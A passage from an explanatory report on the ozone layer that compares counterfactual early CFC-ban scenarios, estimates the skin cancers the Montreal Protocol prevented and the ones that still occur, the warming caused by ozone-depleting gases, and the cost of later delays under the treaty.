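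A rough calculation can show which is more likely. In the previous section's worked example, ten years of reported CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions still account for about 200 parts per trillion of polar EESC in 2067. Adding a quarter for companies that didn't report makes 250, or 25 for each year of emissions. The scenario cuts roughly three-quarters of about twenty years' emissions, equivalent to fifteen full years, which lowers polar EESC in the 2060s by about 375 parts per trillion.

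The number of years this saves depends on how fast EESC is falling by then. In 2050, declines in CFC-11 and CFC-12 will together lower EESC by only about 11 parts per trillion a year, and declines in the other gases by a few more. At 15 a year, a head start of 375 parts per trillion saves 25 years. It would save only 12 years if EESC were falling by about 31 a year in the middle of the century, which is faster than the average of 27 since the peak. A decline of this kind slows with time, so 12 years looks like a misreading and 25 is the better figure.

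The same method gives some support to the lower peaks. After allowing for companies that didn't report, each year of emissions added about 1.3% to the middle-latitude peak and 1.6% to the polar one. Removing three-quarters of the emissions from 1975 until the air present at each peak left the ground lowers the middle-latitude peak by about 18%, close to the published 20%, and the polar peak by about 24%, some way below the published 30%. The smaller CFCs don't obviously explain the polar gap, since Willi and colleagues found that they made little difference. It seems reasonable to treat the 30% as a high estimate.

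### Why only one study prevents the ozone hole

The two scenarios compare as follows.

| | Modelled in 2003 | Modelled in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First cuts | 1978 | 1975 |
| Gases cut | All ozone-depleting substances | CFCs only |
| Size of the cut | Half in 1978, three-quarters by 1988 | About 83% of the main CFC uses at first, 67% by 1987 |
| End of production | Never | As in the actual treaty |
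| Highest chlorine | 1.9 parts per billion, against 2.9 in the same model's version of history | 20% lower in the middle latitudes, 30% lower at the poles |
| Ozone hole | None | Opens, but stays smaller |
| Extra cost | 13% in the text, 25% in the table | Not estimated |

The studies disagree partly because Ha-Duong's team cut every ozone-depleting substance, while Willi and colleagues cut only CFCs. In 2000, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and the ten smaller gases together supplied about 1,290 parts per trillion of polar EESC. If an earlier agreement had also halved that amount, the polar peak in the CFC-only scenario would have dropped from about 2,830 to about 2,200 parts per trillion.

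That is still above 2,000, the level at which Willi and colleagues think a discernible hole forms. The calculation also overstates the reduction, because the smaller gases include CFC-113, which the scenario had already removed, and because some of the carbon tetrachloride was in the air before 1975. The 2003 scenario cuts CFCs themselves later and by less, so it seems unlikely to have prevented the hole when the stronger cut fell far short.

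The threshold explains the rest. Both studies use 2 parts per billion, which is reasonable. A scientific review group gave a similar range, 1.5 to 2, for the years before the hole appeared, in a report read out during McDonald's libel case against two British campaigners, according to McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994). But the threshold comes from measurements and estimates in which chlorine reached 2 parts per billion in about 1980 and peaked at about 3.8. When the 2003 model simulates what actually happened, chlorine peaks at only 2.9.

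The model's chlorine figures are therefore too low throughout, or they leave out something the measured scale includes, such as bromine. The model never reached 3 parts per billion, but the review group put the stratosphere at about that level when it wrote, according to McSpotlight's transcript. The group wrote before governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production, since it still expected chlorine to rise throughout the next century under the treaty's terms.

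Mégie's own account contains the same mismatch. He gives the chlorine level as 1.2 parts per billion in 1978 and 2.0 in 1980. Chlorine was rising by only about 0.1 a year at the time, so it can't have risen by 0.8 in two years. The 1.2 looks like a result from the model and the 2.0 like a measured or assessed value.

The model's chlorine values are too low, so the threshold for the ozone hole has to be lowered to match. In the model, the hole should open at about 1.5 parts per billion instead of 2 if the values are too low by a constant proportion, or at about 1.1 if they are too low by a constant amount. Chlorine in the scenario levels off at 1.9, above both thresholds.

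In the model's simulation of the real world, the value was 1.2 in 1978 and rose by 0.1 a year, so it would have reached 1.9 in about 1985. The ozone hole was already open by then, with October ozone at Halley Bay below 200 Dobson units in 1984.

The two studies agree much better than their conclusions suggest, even though they used different models and different assumptions about what governments would do. In the 2003 scenario, chlorine peaks about a third lower than in the same model's historical run, at roughly the 1985 level. In the 2021 scenario, polar EESC peaks 30% lower, also at roughly the 1985 level. One group reported no ozone hole only because of the threshold it chose.

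This correction also changes the later part of the 2003 scenario. If chlorine had stayed near its 1985 level, the ozone hole would have kept opening every spring for as long as production went on. Mégie lists the continued essential uses as an advantage of early action, but those uses would have prevented the recovery that the actual treaty is now producing.

### Whether anyone could have prevented the hole after 1974

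Willi and colleagues conclude that the warning of 1974 "was already too late to avoid the Antarctic ozone hole". The air's travel time supports this conclusion. The polar air of 1980 had left the ground in about 1974 or 1975 and already carried about 2,000 parts per trillion of EESC. Even if every CFC factory had closed on the day *Nature* published Molina and Rowland's paper, chlorine over Antarctica would still have reached the threshold.

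New modelling suggests the damage started even earlier. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, asked when scientists could first have detected ozone loss if modern satellites had existed since 1950. They used sixteen simulations of the same history that differed only in their starting conditions. The average shows the effect of outside influences such as industrial gases, and the spread shows how much ozone varies by chance. The researchers counted a loss as detectable once the trend since 1950 was about twice the chance variation and stayed that way.

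By this test, the loss was detectable in 1976 in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, where the ozone hole forms. The air there had left the ground in the early 1970s, before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone loss. In the upper stratosphere over the tropics, the loss was detectable as early as 1957, because ozone there varies so little that even a small loss stands out.

Scientists could not have seen this happening at the time, because the instruments didn't exist and the change in total ozone overhead was too small to detect at any latitude. A detectable trend is also much smaller than an ozone hole. But the 1976 date makes it very unlikely that any ban after 1974 could have kept Antarctic ozone completely unharmed.

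The earliest ozone losses came mainly from carbon tetrachloride, which is not a CFC. Companies in the United States were using it as an industrial solvent by 1914, and its use was widespread by the 1930s, about two decades before CFCs became common. Guan and colleagues calculate that it supplied 69% of the human-made EESC in the upper stratosphere in 1950 and 56% in 1960. Governments in 1975 would probably have overlooked it, as they did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, because Molina and Rowland's paper and the campaigns that followed were about CFCs. But leaving it out of an earlier ban would have mattered less than its history suggests, since by 2000 it accounted for only about a tenth of the polar total.

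A ban could have changed how deep the hole became and how long it lasted. The hole's formation is a legacy of CFCs used well before the warning, but Willi and colleagues go too far when they write that its continuation is too. If emissions of all ozone-depleting substances had stopped in 1975, polar EESC would have stayed around 2,000 parts per trillion in the early 1980s, while the last spray cans emptied and old refrigerators leaked, and then declined. Methyl chloroform would have disappeared within about a decade. There might have been a faint hole for some years, perhaps unnoticed among natural variations. The hole has lasted more than four decades because of the ozone-depleting substances companies made after 1974.

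A total halt was never possible, though, and with a realistic ban the hole would still have been obvious. In both scenarios chlorine reaches about its 1985 level and stays near it for years. At that level, spring ozone at Halley Bay was already down by 40%, enough to alarm the world. A faster ban would have prevented the much larger losses that followed, including the loss of two-thirds of the ozone in a few weeks in 1987, but not the hole that Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported.

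It is harder to say whether scientists would have reported the ozone loss at the same time. Mégie points out that if chlorine had stayed below the threshold, nobody would have discovered the reactions on cloud particles, and chemists would still believe that reactions between gases explained everything. It would then have been harder to convince sceptics that a second round of cuts was necessary. His scenario assumes that governments would make those cuts in 1988 in response to a 5% loss at an altitude where there is little ozone.

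The scenario also gives governments information they could not have had. They settle on 200,000 tonnes a year because that keeps chlorine below 2 parts per billion, but scientists only know that level matters because the ozone hole opened when chlorine reached it. Without the hole, a government choosing a limit in 1988 would have relied on the models of the time, which predicted ozone losses of a few per cent over a century. Those models gave no reason to stop at 2 parts per billion instead of 3 or 4. Unless governments had later ended production anyway as a precaution, the hole might have opened later, unexpectedly, when more equipment depended on CFCs.

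## Turning ozone loss into illness and warming

By a rough estimate, a realistic ban in the mid-1970s might have prevented 1 to 1.5 million skin cancers in the United States over about 120 years. The best-known figure, the 443 million American cases that the treaty prevents, is much larger because it is measured against a world that never limits CFCs. An earlier ban could have reduced only the illness that ozone loss causes even with the treaty as governments carried it out. Estimating that illness requires calculating how much ozone loss increases ultraviolet light, and how much disease that light causes decades later.

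### From ozone to ultraviolet

EPA has estimated the illness that ozone loss causes since the 1980s, and EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) sets out its current method. The model converts emissions of 16 ozone-depleting substances into EESC, and then converts EESC into ozone with a rule taken from satellite measurements. Between 1980 and 1990, EESC rose by 438 parts per trillion while satellites recorded how much ozone each latitude lost in each month. The model scales that loss up or down:

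ozone(year) = ozone(1980) + (*A* / *B*) × [EESC(year) − EESC(1980)]

*A* is the change in ozone over the decade at a given latitude and month, and *B* is the 438. Ozone loss in the model therefore depends on how far EESC is above its 1980 level, not on its total. EPA considers this reasonable for the middle latitudes, where most Americans live, but not for Antarctica, where losses grow suddenly once chlorine passes a threshold.

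Some ultraviolet wavelengths harm people much more than others, so researchers weight each one by how strongly it causes a disease. For skin cancer, the weights come from experiments on hairless mice, adjusted for human skin, which lets less light through. For cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, they come from laboratory experiments on pig lenses.

*Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates* (Lee-Taylor, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to the United States and Australia. At 35 degrees from the equator, roughly the middle of both populations, ozone loss peaked at 3–4% in the 1990s and harmful ultraviolet radiation rose by 4–5%. Each 1% of ozone lost therefore added about 1.3% to the ultraviolet dose.

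Measurements have confirmed only part of this. In *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, Bernhard, Bais and colleagues (2023) report UV measurements from 17 mostly clean-air sites between 1996 and 2018. Where the records were long enough to show a trend, it was small or indistinguishable from zero, as models predicted for a world with the treaty. Without the treaty, the UV index would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live, according to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*, a review from the UN's panel on the effects of ozone loss. But ozone loss was already near its worst in 1996, so the measurements began too late to capture the earlier rise in UV.

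Clouds and dirty air also change the ultraviolet dose, sometimes more than ozone does. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013), in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, mention European stations where two-thirds of the change in ultraviolet came from declining cloud cover. Lee-Taylor and colleagues estimate that airborne particles reduce ultraviolet at the ground by 10–30% in both countries they studied. EPA's model leaves out clouds and particles. Omitting them hardly affects the percentage change in ultraviolet due to ozone, but their influence makes the effect of ozone very hard to pick out in a city's ultraviolet records.

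### From ultraviolet to disease

The next link in the chain is the biological amplification factor (BAF), the percentage rise in a disease for each 1% rise in the ultraviolet dose that people accumulate over their lives:

cases = *k* × dose<sup>BAF</sup>

Here *k* is a constant that makes the formula match the number of cases doctors already see. Doctors divide skin cancers into melanoma, which is rarer but more often fatal, and keratinocyte cancers (mainly basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma), which are very common and rarely fatal. The table gives the factors Lee-Taylor and colleagues used, the effect of a lifetime with 4.5% more ultraviolet (calculated from the formula), and the largest increase their model predicts.

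| Disease | BAF | Rise after a lifetime with 4.5% more ultraviolet | Largest rise in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 12% | 4.7% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 6% | 2–3% |
| Melanoma | 0.54 ± 0.4 | 2.4% | about 1% |
| Cataract | 0.21 ± 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The predicted increases are less than half of the lifetime values because ultraviolet was 4.5% higher only briefly, so nobody will live a whole life under the ozone layer of the 1990s.

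The abstract of Lee-Taylor and colleagues' paper gives a peak of 5% for keratinocyte cancers, but that figure fits only squamous cell carcinoma. For all keratinocyte cancers together, their model gives 2.9% in Australia and 3.2% in the United States.

The factors are very uncertain, most of all the one for melanoma. It comes from a 1991 analysis of American data, which gave an error of ±0.02. That figure covered only how well a curve fitted the data, so van Dijk and colleagues raised it to ±0.4. The true factor could therefore be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94, and a lifetime with 4.5% more ultraviolet could raise melanoma by anywhere from 0.6% to 4.2%. This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of deaths.

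The formula is also used for very different increases in ultraviolet. EPA's model defaults to a straight-line version, in which the percentage rise in cases is the BAF times the percentage rise in dose. For a 4.5% rise in ultraviolet, the straight line gives 11.7% more squamous cell carcinoma and the full formula gives 12.1%. If the dose triples, as it might in a world without the treaty, the straight line gives about 6 times as many cases and the full formula about 17 times as many. The choice of version therefore has a large effect on estimates of the harm the treaty prevented, but little effect on estimates of the harm that remains despite it. Neither version is well supported at triple the dose.

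### Ageing, delay and behaviour

Skin cancers take decades to appear. In these models, the risk at any age depends on all the ultraviolet radiation a person has received, so a child who received extra radiation in 1995 carries a slightly higher risk for life. EPA expects the extra melanomas in the United States to peak around 2036, about four decades after the worst ozone loss. Van Dijk and colleagues put the peak for all skin cancers around the middle of the century.

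People born between about 1960 and 2000 are the most affected, because they live through all or most of the period of thin ozone. EPA finds a little extra illness among people born as early as 1920, who were about 60 when the losses began, and none among those born in 2040 or later. Some of the extra cancers will appear after 2100, about half a century after the ozone layer should return to normal. EPA gives exposure at every age the same weight, and warns that the real delay between exposure and illness may be longer for some diseases.

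Ageing makes the skin cancers caused by ozone loss hard to see in the statistics. In Lee-Taylor and colleagues' model, keratinocyte cancers in the United States rise from 482,000 cases in 1980 to 912,000 in 2020, but the rate for people of a given age barely changes. Nearly all of the increase comes from a larger and older population. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate that ageing alone will double skin cancer rates in Europe and the United States by 2100 and triple them worldwide. Doctors also cannot tell which of their skin cancer patients would have been healthy under a thicker ozone layer.

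Behaviour and skin type affect skin cancer rates much more than ozone does. Australians receive about 24% more ultraviolet than Americans because they live closer to the equator and under thinner ozone. According to the amplification factors, Australia should therefore have 1.5 to 2 times as much squamous cell carcinoma, but it has six times as much. Lee-Taylor and colleagues attribute the rest to skin type, habits and how often doctors check for cancer. Since 1980, recorded melanoma in Australia has risen far above the model's projections, while keratinocyte cancers have followed them quite closely. If Australians had spent more time in the sun, both should have exceeded the projections, so more screening for melanoma is a more likely explanation.

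The models assume that people's habits in the sun stay the same. Any error from this assumption partly cancels out, because a study uses the same habits in both of the scenarios it compares. Some error remains because the extra cases are a percentage of the normal ones. If holidays in the sun double a country's normal rate, they also double the number of cases caused by ozone loss.

### What the treaty prevented

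*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence* (Slaper, Velders and colleagues, 1996), the first of these comparisons, appeared in *Nature* nine years after the treaty. It projected skin cancer rates among white-skinned people in Europe and the United States under three sets of rules. With no limits on ozone-depleting substances, rates would rise to as much as four times their normal level by 2100. Under the treaty as signed in 1987, they would double by then and still be rising. Under the Copenhagen terms of 1992, they would peak at almost 10% above normal, about 60 years after the ozone minimum of around 2000.

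Van Dijk and colleagues extended the calculation to the whole world, using the ozone maps that Morgenstern's team had produced for its two snapshots, with 3.5 and 9 parts per billion of chlorine. They found that the treaty prevents two million skin cancers a year by 2030, or 14% of the cases that would otherwise occur. The largest reductions are in Australia and the south-west of the United States, at up to 1,500 cases a year per million people.

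Chlorine would have taken decades to reach 9 parts per billion, so people alive in 2030 would have received much of their lifetime dose under thicker ozone. Two million is therefore probably too high for that year. But the comparison world has chlorine near its actual peak, which biases the estimate downward. Van Dijk and colleagues call their work an order-of-magnitude analysis.

EPA's totals are much larger because they add up many years. Willi and colleagues quote an earlier EPA estimate that more than 280 million skin cancers, 1.6 million deaths and 45 million cataracts would be avoided in the United States, with health benefits worth about $4.2 trillion between 1990 and 2165. The 2020 update raised the number of cancers avoided to 443 million, mainly because the US Census Bureau now projects a larger population, and does so further ahead. Madronich and colleagues published the same totals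 in a journal in 2021, and ACOM, the American atmospheric laboratory that helped build the model, summarises them on its website.

| Estimate | People and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaper and colleagues | White-skinned people in Europe and the United States, to 2100 | Rates without ozone loss | Up to 4 times with no controls, 2 times under the 1987 terms, almost 10% higher under the 1992 terms |
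| Van Dijk and colleagues | Whole world, in 2030 | 9 parts per billion of chlorine against 3.5 | 2 million fewer skin cancers a year |
| EPA, earlier estimate | United States, 1990–2165 | Full treaty against none | More than 280 million fewer skin cancers |
| EPA, 2020 | Americans born 1890–2100, over their whole lives | Full treaty against no controls | 443 million fewer skin cancers, 2.3 million fewer deaths |
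| EPA, 2020 | United States, cases occurring 1980–2100 | Full treaty against no controls | 104 million fewer skin cancers, 550,000 fewer deaths |

The last two rows come from the same model and the same two scenarios. They differ because people born near the end of this century live into the next, so 339 million of the 443 million avoided cancers, about three-quarters, would occur after 2100. EPA says it has no confidence in its results once ozone loss becomes catastrophic, which happens after 2065 in the scenario without controls. The model also holds the population constant after 2060 because there is no census projection for later years. The 104 million cancers avoided by 2100 is a better number to quote, although some of those would also occur after 2065.

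The journal article's press release, *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* (Hosansky, 2021), correctly describes the 443 million as cases prevented for people "born in the United States through the end of this century". A reader could easily take this to mean cases prevented by the end of this century.

EPA estimates that the later amendments account for 39 million of the 104 million cancers avoided up to 2100, and for more than half of the 443 million. The 1987 terms alone would only have delayed the catastrophe by about 40 years.

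### The cancers people still get

At their separate peaks, the extra illnesses per year in the United States under the actual phase-out are as follows, according to EPA.

| Illness | Extra cases a year at the peak |
|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 24,000 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 12,000 |
| Melanoma | 1,000 |
| Cataract | about 5,000 |
| Deaths from melanoma | 130 |
| Deaths from keratinocyte cancers | 60 |

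Together, these add up to about 37,000 extra skin cancers and 190 deaths a year. The cataract figure is an upper limit because EPA's records include all three kinds of cataract, and only one has a clear link to ultraviolet light.

Counting only the peak year exaggerates the harm, so a total over the whole period is more useful. If extra cases per year rise from zero in 1980 to a peak and fall back to zero by about 2100, roughly in a triangle, the total is half the peak times the length of the period, or 2.2 million skin cancers and 11,000 deaths. The treaty prevents nearly fifty times as many skin cancers up to 2100 as the number of extra cases that still occur.

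Australia, with less than a tenth of America's population, has a heavier burden for its size. Lee-Taylor and colleagues expect its keratinocyte cancer cases to rise from 412,000 in 2020 to 740,000 in 2060. A peak increase of 2.9% would mean 12,000 to 21,000 extra cases a year.

Van Dijk and colleagues give residual harm by region, as extra skin cancers a year per million people at the peak:

- 170–200 in north-east Australia
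- 100–150 in New Zealand
- 90–120 in China
- 80–110 in the south-western United States
- 30–40 in western Europe
- none, or slightly fewer cases than normal, in Congo

The American figure agrees with EPA's, since 37,000 cases among some 400 million people is about 93 per million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams took their amplification factors for keratinocyte cancers from the same mouse experiments.

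Van Dijk and colleagues' figure for Australia looks too low. Lee-Taylor and colleagues' rates imply nearly 400 extra keratinocyte cancers a year per million Australians, about twice as many. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that northern ozone recovers much earlier in their climate model, between 2010 and 2020, than in most other models. Their estimate for western Europe is also near the bottom of Slaper and colleagues' range of 25–147.

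The Chinese figure of 90 extra cases per million, by contrast, may be too high. Van Dijk and colleagues found that ozone loss caused at most 4% of any region's cases, so the figure implies a total of at least 2,250 cases per million, nearly twice Amsterdam's 1,170 in 1990. The model assumes that poorer countries fail to record most of their skin cancers, and a large correction for missing records can produce high estimates almost anywhere.

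Van Dijk and colleagues put the peak worldwide increase in skin cancer at about 2%. They estimated that the treaty would prevent two million cases a year, or 14% of the total without it. That leaves about 12 million cases a year, and 2% of that is some 250,000. The same triangle calculation used for the United States gives a worldwide residual harm of about 15 million skin cancers. Farman's old remark that no one was dead or harmed by ozone loss now looks much too optimistic, as does the forecast in *Late lessons* of only some thousands of extra cancers over fifty years.

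Van Dijk and colleagues describe this residual harm as risk that was already unavoidable when people recognised the problem, which is fair only if recognition came in 1985. Factories produced much of the responsible CFC after June 1974, and some of it after the treaty.

### What an earlier ban would have saved

Willi and colleagues estimated how an earlier ban would have changed chlorine and radiative forcing, but not illness. The studies of residual harm assume the actual phase-out. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the illness an earlier ban would have prevented, which is not a published result.

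Ozone loss depends on how far chlorine rises above its 1980 level, so reducing the cancers by 20% to match the 20% cut in the middle-latitude chlorine peak would greatly understate the benefit of an earlier ban. EESC over the middle latitudes was about 1,200 parts per trillion in 1980 and peaked at 1,931, an excess of about 730. A peak 20% lower would have been about 1,545, an excess of only 345. The earlier ban would therefore have prevented slightly more than half of the ozone loss in the worst year.

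It would also have shortened the period of thin ozone by about 20 years. EPA's model has middle-latitude ozone back to normal in 2047, 67 years after 1980, so the earlier ban would have cut this to about 47. If the excess chlorine in both worlds rises and falls roughly in a triangle, the total over the years is about a third as large with the earlier ban:

(345 / 730) × (47 / 67) ≈ 0.33

Cancer risk depends on the total UV dose, so an earlier ban would probably have avoided between half and two-thirds of the residual harm. Half is the reduction in the worst year, and two-thirds is the reduction over the whole period.

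| | Residual harm | Avoided by the earlier ban (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| US skin cancers a year at the peak | 37,000 | 18,000–25,000 |
| US skin cancers, total | 2.2 million | 1.1–1.5 million |
| US skin cancer deaths, total | 11,000 | 6,000–8,000 |
| World skin cancers, total | 15 million | 7–10 million |

If about one in every 200 cases were fatal, as in the United States, the worldwide cases would lead to 35,000 to 50,000 deaths. The death rate could be higher where people see a doctor late.

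Lee-Taylor and colleagues put the error in these numbers, over the full chain from emissions to cases, at nearly a factor of two. Van Dijk and colleagues, following an analysis by Slaper's team, allow for a factor of ten either way. The smaller error seems reasonable for the United States, which has good melanoma records and where two models agree. The larger one is safer for the world. A comparison between two chlorine scenarios is more reliable than either scenario alone, because most of the errors in the amplification factors affect both equally. The finding that the earlier ban would have prevented at least half of the residual harm is therefore much more certain than the estimate that the residual harm is 2.2 million cases.

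EPA could improve on this quite easily. Its model lets a user add or subtract emissions of each of the 16 substances in any year, so someone could enter Willi and colleagues' scenario and get an estimate of the cancers. But EPA does not release the software to outside researchers.

An earlier ban might also have changed behaviour in ways that no model includes. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, the UN panel's 2020 update, suggests that alarm about the ozone layer probably helped to increase investment in sunscreen and sun-safety campaigns. If governments had dealt with CFCs quietly in the 1970s, people might have taken longer to learn to cover up. Ozone loss raises keratinocyte cancers by only about 3%, so the change in habits would not have to be very large to cancel the gain. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat the estimate as the difference in cancers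 that hospitals would have recorded. The panel also notes that sunlight has health benefits, and that the treaty's effect on these is unclear.

### Warming that has already happened

CFCs warmed the climate noticeably in the twentieth century, most of all in the Arctic. *Substantial twentieth-century Arctic warming caused by ozone-depleting substances* (Polvani, Previdi and colleagues, 2020) compared two sets of climate model runs for 1955 to 2005, when the gases were building up fastest. In one set everything changed as it did in reality, and in the other ozone-depleting substances stayed at their 1955 levels. In the second set, the Arctic warmed half as much and lost half as much sea ice, and global warming was about a third smaller.

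In *Large Contribution of Ozone-Depleting Substances to Global and Arctic Warming in the Late 20th Century*, Sigmond, Polvani and colleagues (2023) attributed similar shares of warming to these substances, about 30% globally and 37% in the Arctic. The two papers share authors, so they are not fully independent.

Ozone-depleting substances can account for a third of the warming, despite contributing less than a fifth as much radiative forcing as carbon dioxide, because the shares refer to net warming. Sulphate pollution cooled the planet over the same decades and offset part of the warming from carbon dioxide, so the shares of all the warming gases add up to more than 100%. The world warmed by roughly 0.6°C between 1955 and 2005, so the ozone-depleting substances' share is about 0.2°C. In a typical climate model, each extra watt per square metre causes about 0.45°C of warming in the short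 run, so the 0.32 watts per square metre from these gases should cause about 0.15°C, which is reasonably close.

Researchers disagree about how much of this warming was cancelled by ozone loss. Velders's team put the offset at about a fifth, and Polvani's and Sigmond's teams both found it small. Morgenstern, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) found a much larger offset in *Reappraisal of the climate impacts of ozone-depleting substances*. They compared several climate models with satellite records of ozone loss, and concluded that ozone loss and related changes offset 0.25 to 0.4 watts per square metre. That would cancel most or all of the warming from the gases themselves.

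The climate benefit of an earlier ban depends on which estimate of the warming from ozone-depleting substances is right. Willi and colleagues' scenario lowers peak forcing by 0.12 watts per square metre, about three-eighths of the total from these substances. At 0.45°C per watt per square metre, less a fifth for the ozone offset, that would avoid about 0.04°C of warming. Three-eighths of the 0.2°C implied by Polvani's result is nearly 0.08°C. Applying the same fraction to the published estimates of these substances' share of Arctic warming gives between a seventh and a fifth of the warming there from 1955 to 2005. These are upper limits for those years, because the oceans take time to respond to a change in forcing. If Morgenstern's larger offset is correct, an earlier ban would have made little difference to global temperature, since the ozone it saved would have trapped about as much heat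 as the CFCs it prevented.

The ozone hole also changed the weather of the southern hemisphere. Ozone loss each spring cools the air over Antarctica, so the polar vortex lasts longer. The following summer, the belt of westerly winds that circles the Southern Ocean moves closer to the pole, and its rain moves with it. *A pause in Southern Hemisphere circulation trends due to the Montreal Protocol* (Banerjee, Fyfe and colleagues, 2020) showed that this shift stopped in about 2000, when chlorine over Antarctica was reaching its peak.

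With the earlier ban, chlorine over Antarctica would have peaked about 830 parts per trillion above its 1980 level, instead of about 2,045. The winds would almost certainly have shifted less towards the pole, but not necessarily in proportion to the chlorine. Ozone in the heart of the hole falls to nearly zero at some altitudes each spring, so extra chlorine there has little left to destroy. Greenhouse gases also push the winds towards the pole, so some of the shift would have happened under any CFC policy.

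## What later delays under the treaty cost

After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, they continued to act slowly, and most of these delays set back the ozone layer's recovery by about two to seven years each. The delay before the treaty had a much larger effect, since a ban in the mid-1970s brings recovery forward by 20 to 25 years in Willi and colleagues' model. Researchers can measure the later delays better because they have regular air samples from around the world and the faster alternative is usually obvious.

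| What governments allowed | Faster alternative | Estimated effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CFC banks left to leak | Destroy what remained in 2020 | About 6 years later, Antarctic |
| A later CFC deadline for developing countries | The same 1996 deadline for everyone | 2–3 years later, poles (rough calculation) |
| Unreported CFC-11, about 2012–2018 | Stop it at once | Small so far; a few years if much of it is in foam |
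| The original HCFC deadlines | The earlier deadlines agreed in 2007 | 4–5 years, which governments avoided |
| Unlimited use of ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials | Cut leaks to 0.5% from 2024 | 7 years later, middle latitudes |

The rows shouldn't be added together, because some apply to the poles and others to the middle latitudes, and because part of the CFC that developing countries bought after 1996 is now in the banks.

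### The banks that nobody had to destroy

No later amendment has required anyone to collect the CFCs in old refrigerators and foam. Lickley and colleagues (2020) checked production records and leak rates against the concentrations measured in the air, and found that these banks of CFCs were larger than international assessments had assumed. They estimated that leaving the banks to leak would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. It would also release the equivalent of 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a tenth of what the modelled 1970s ban would have avoided by 2000.

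Six years is an upper limit, because nobody could recover all the gas. Much of the CFC-11 is in foam inside the walls of buildings, and people find it only during demolition. Other banks are still in use. Aircraft carry halon 1301 to put out fires because airlines have no good alternative, according to IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) on that year's meeting of the treaty's members.

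Recovery becomes less worthwhile every year because the gas keeps leaking. Foam that leaks at the AFEAS rate of 3.66% a year loses nearly a third of its gas in a decade, and foam installed in 1996 would have lost about two-thirds by 2026. Many countries are only now finding out what they have. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help to pay for the changes in poorer ones, is supporting 127 developing countries to draw up inventories of their banks and plans for collecting and disposing of them, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. In November 2026 the treaty's members approved a new way to destroy concentrated CFCs, which uses an electric arc and steam. The main obstacle, however, has been the cost of getting a few hundred grams of gas out of each old appliance, rather than a lack of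 ways to destroy it.

### Fourteen more years for developing countries

Developing countries reported using roughly a million tonnes of CFCs in the fourteen years between the developed countries' deadline and their own. If half of that was CFC-11 and half CFC-12, it added about 110 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air, as much as the whole world was adding about every 20 months before the treaty.

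This gas was emitted later than that of the 1980s, so more of it will still be in the air in the 2060s. By the same method as before, it will account for about 40 parts per trillion of polar EESC then. EESC will be falling by perhaps 15 parts per trillion a year, so the delay would be two or three years. The million tonnes is a round number, and the estimated delay is proportional to it.

A faster phase-out in developing countries may not have been possible. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had created the Multilateral Fund. Without extra time and money, they might well have stayed out. Developing countries had roughly 4 billion people, so the 1987 allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person came to about 1.2 million tonnes a year, as much as the whole world produced in 1987. If the concession prevented even one year of use at that level, it reduced total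 CFC use.

Rich countries might have secured a shorter grace period by offering more money for earlier conversion. The fund is still fairly small. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over.

### CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the world had officially stopped making CFC-11, apart from small exempted amounts. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as in the decade before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old foam couldn't easily explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

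In 2019, Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions using air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. When the wind blew from eastern China, the samples contained more CFC-11 than expected. The team calculated that emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounts for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The source of the rest is unknown because most of the world is too far from any station for this method to work.

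The direct damage was small. Emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year for six years add about 10 parts per trillion of chlorine, a seventh of what was added in an average year before the treaty. But manufacturers were apparently using the gas to make insulating foam, and in that case most of it is still in the foam. In a 2019 simulation, Dhomse and colleagues found that ten years of such production would delay the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years, with large uncertainties. If total emissions had continued indefinitely at 67,000 tonnes a year, about the level at the time, the delay would have been well over a decade.

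By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their pre-2012 level. It had taken about six years for anyone to publish evidence of the violation, and then about a year to end most of it. This was much quicker than the thirteen years between the first warning and the treaty. There was already a rule to enforce, which China had agreed to.

Detection was the slow part, and governments have done little to speed it up. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, especially in the global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. Proposals to improve reporting and fight illegal trade also ended without a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary. The members asked for more work on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that does not harm ozone. The air also contains more of this gas than reported emissions can explain.

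### The deadline for HCFCs

Governments chose to let HCFCs replace CFCs for a few decades. HCFC-22, the most common, does about one-eighteenth as much damage to ozone per tonne as CFC-11, so the switch helped at first. The harm from HCFCs depended on how long countries kept using them. Rich countries originally had until 2030 to phase them out, and developing countries had until 2040.

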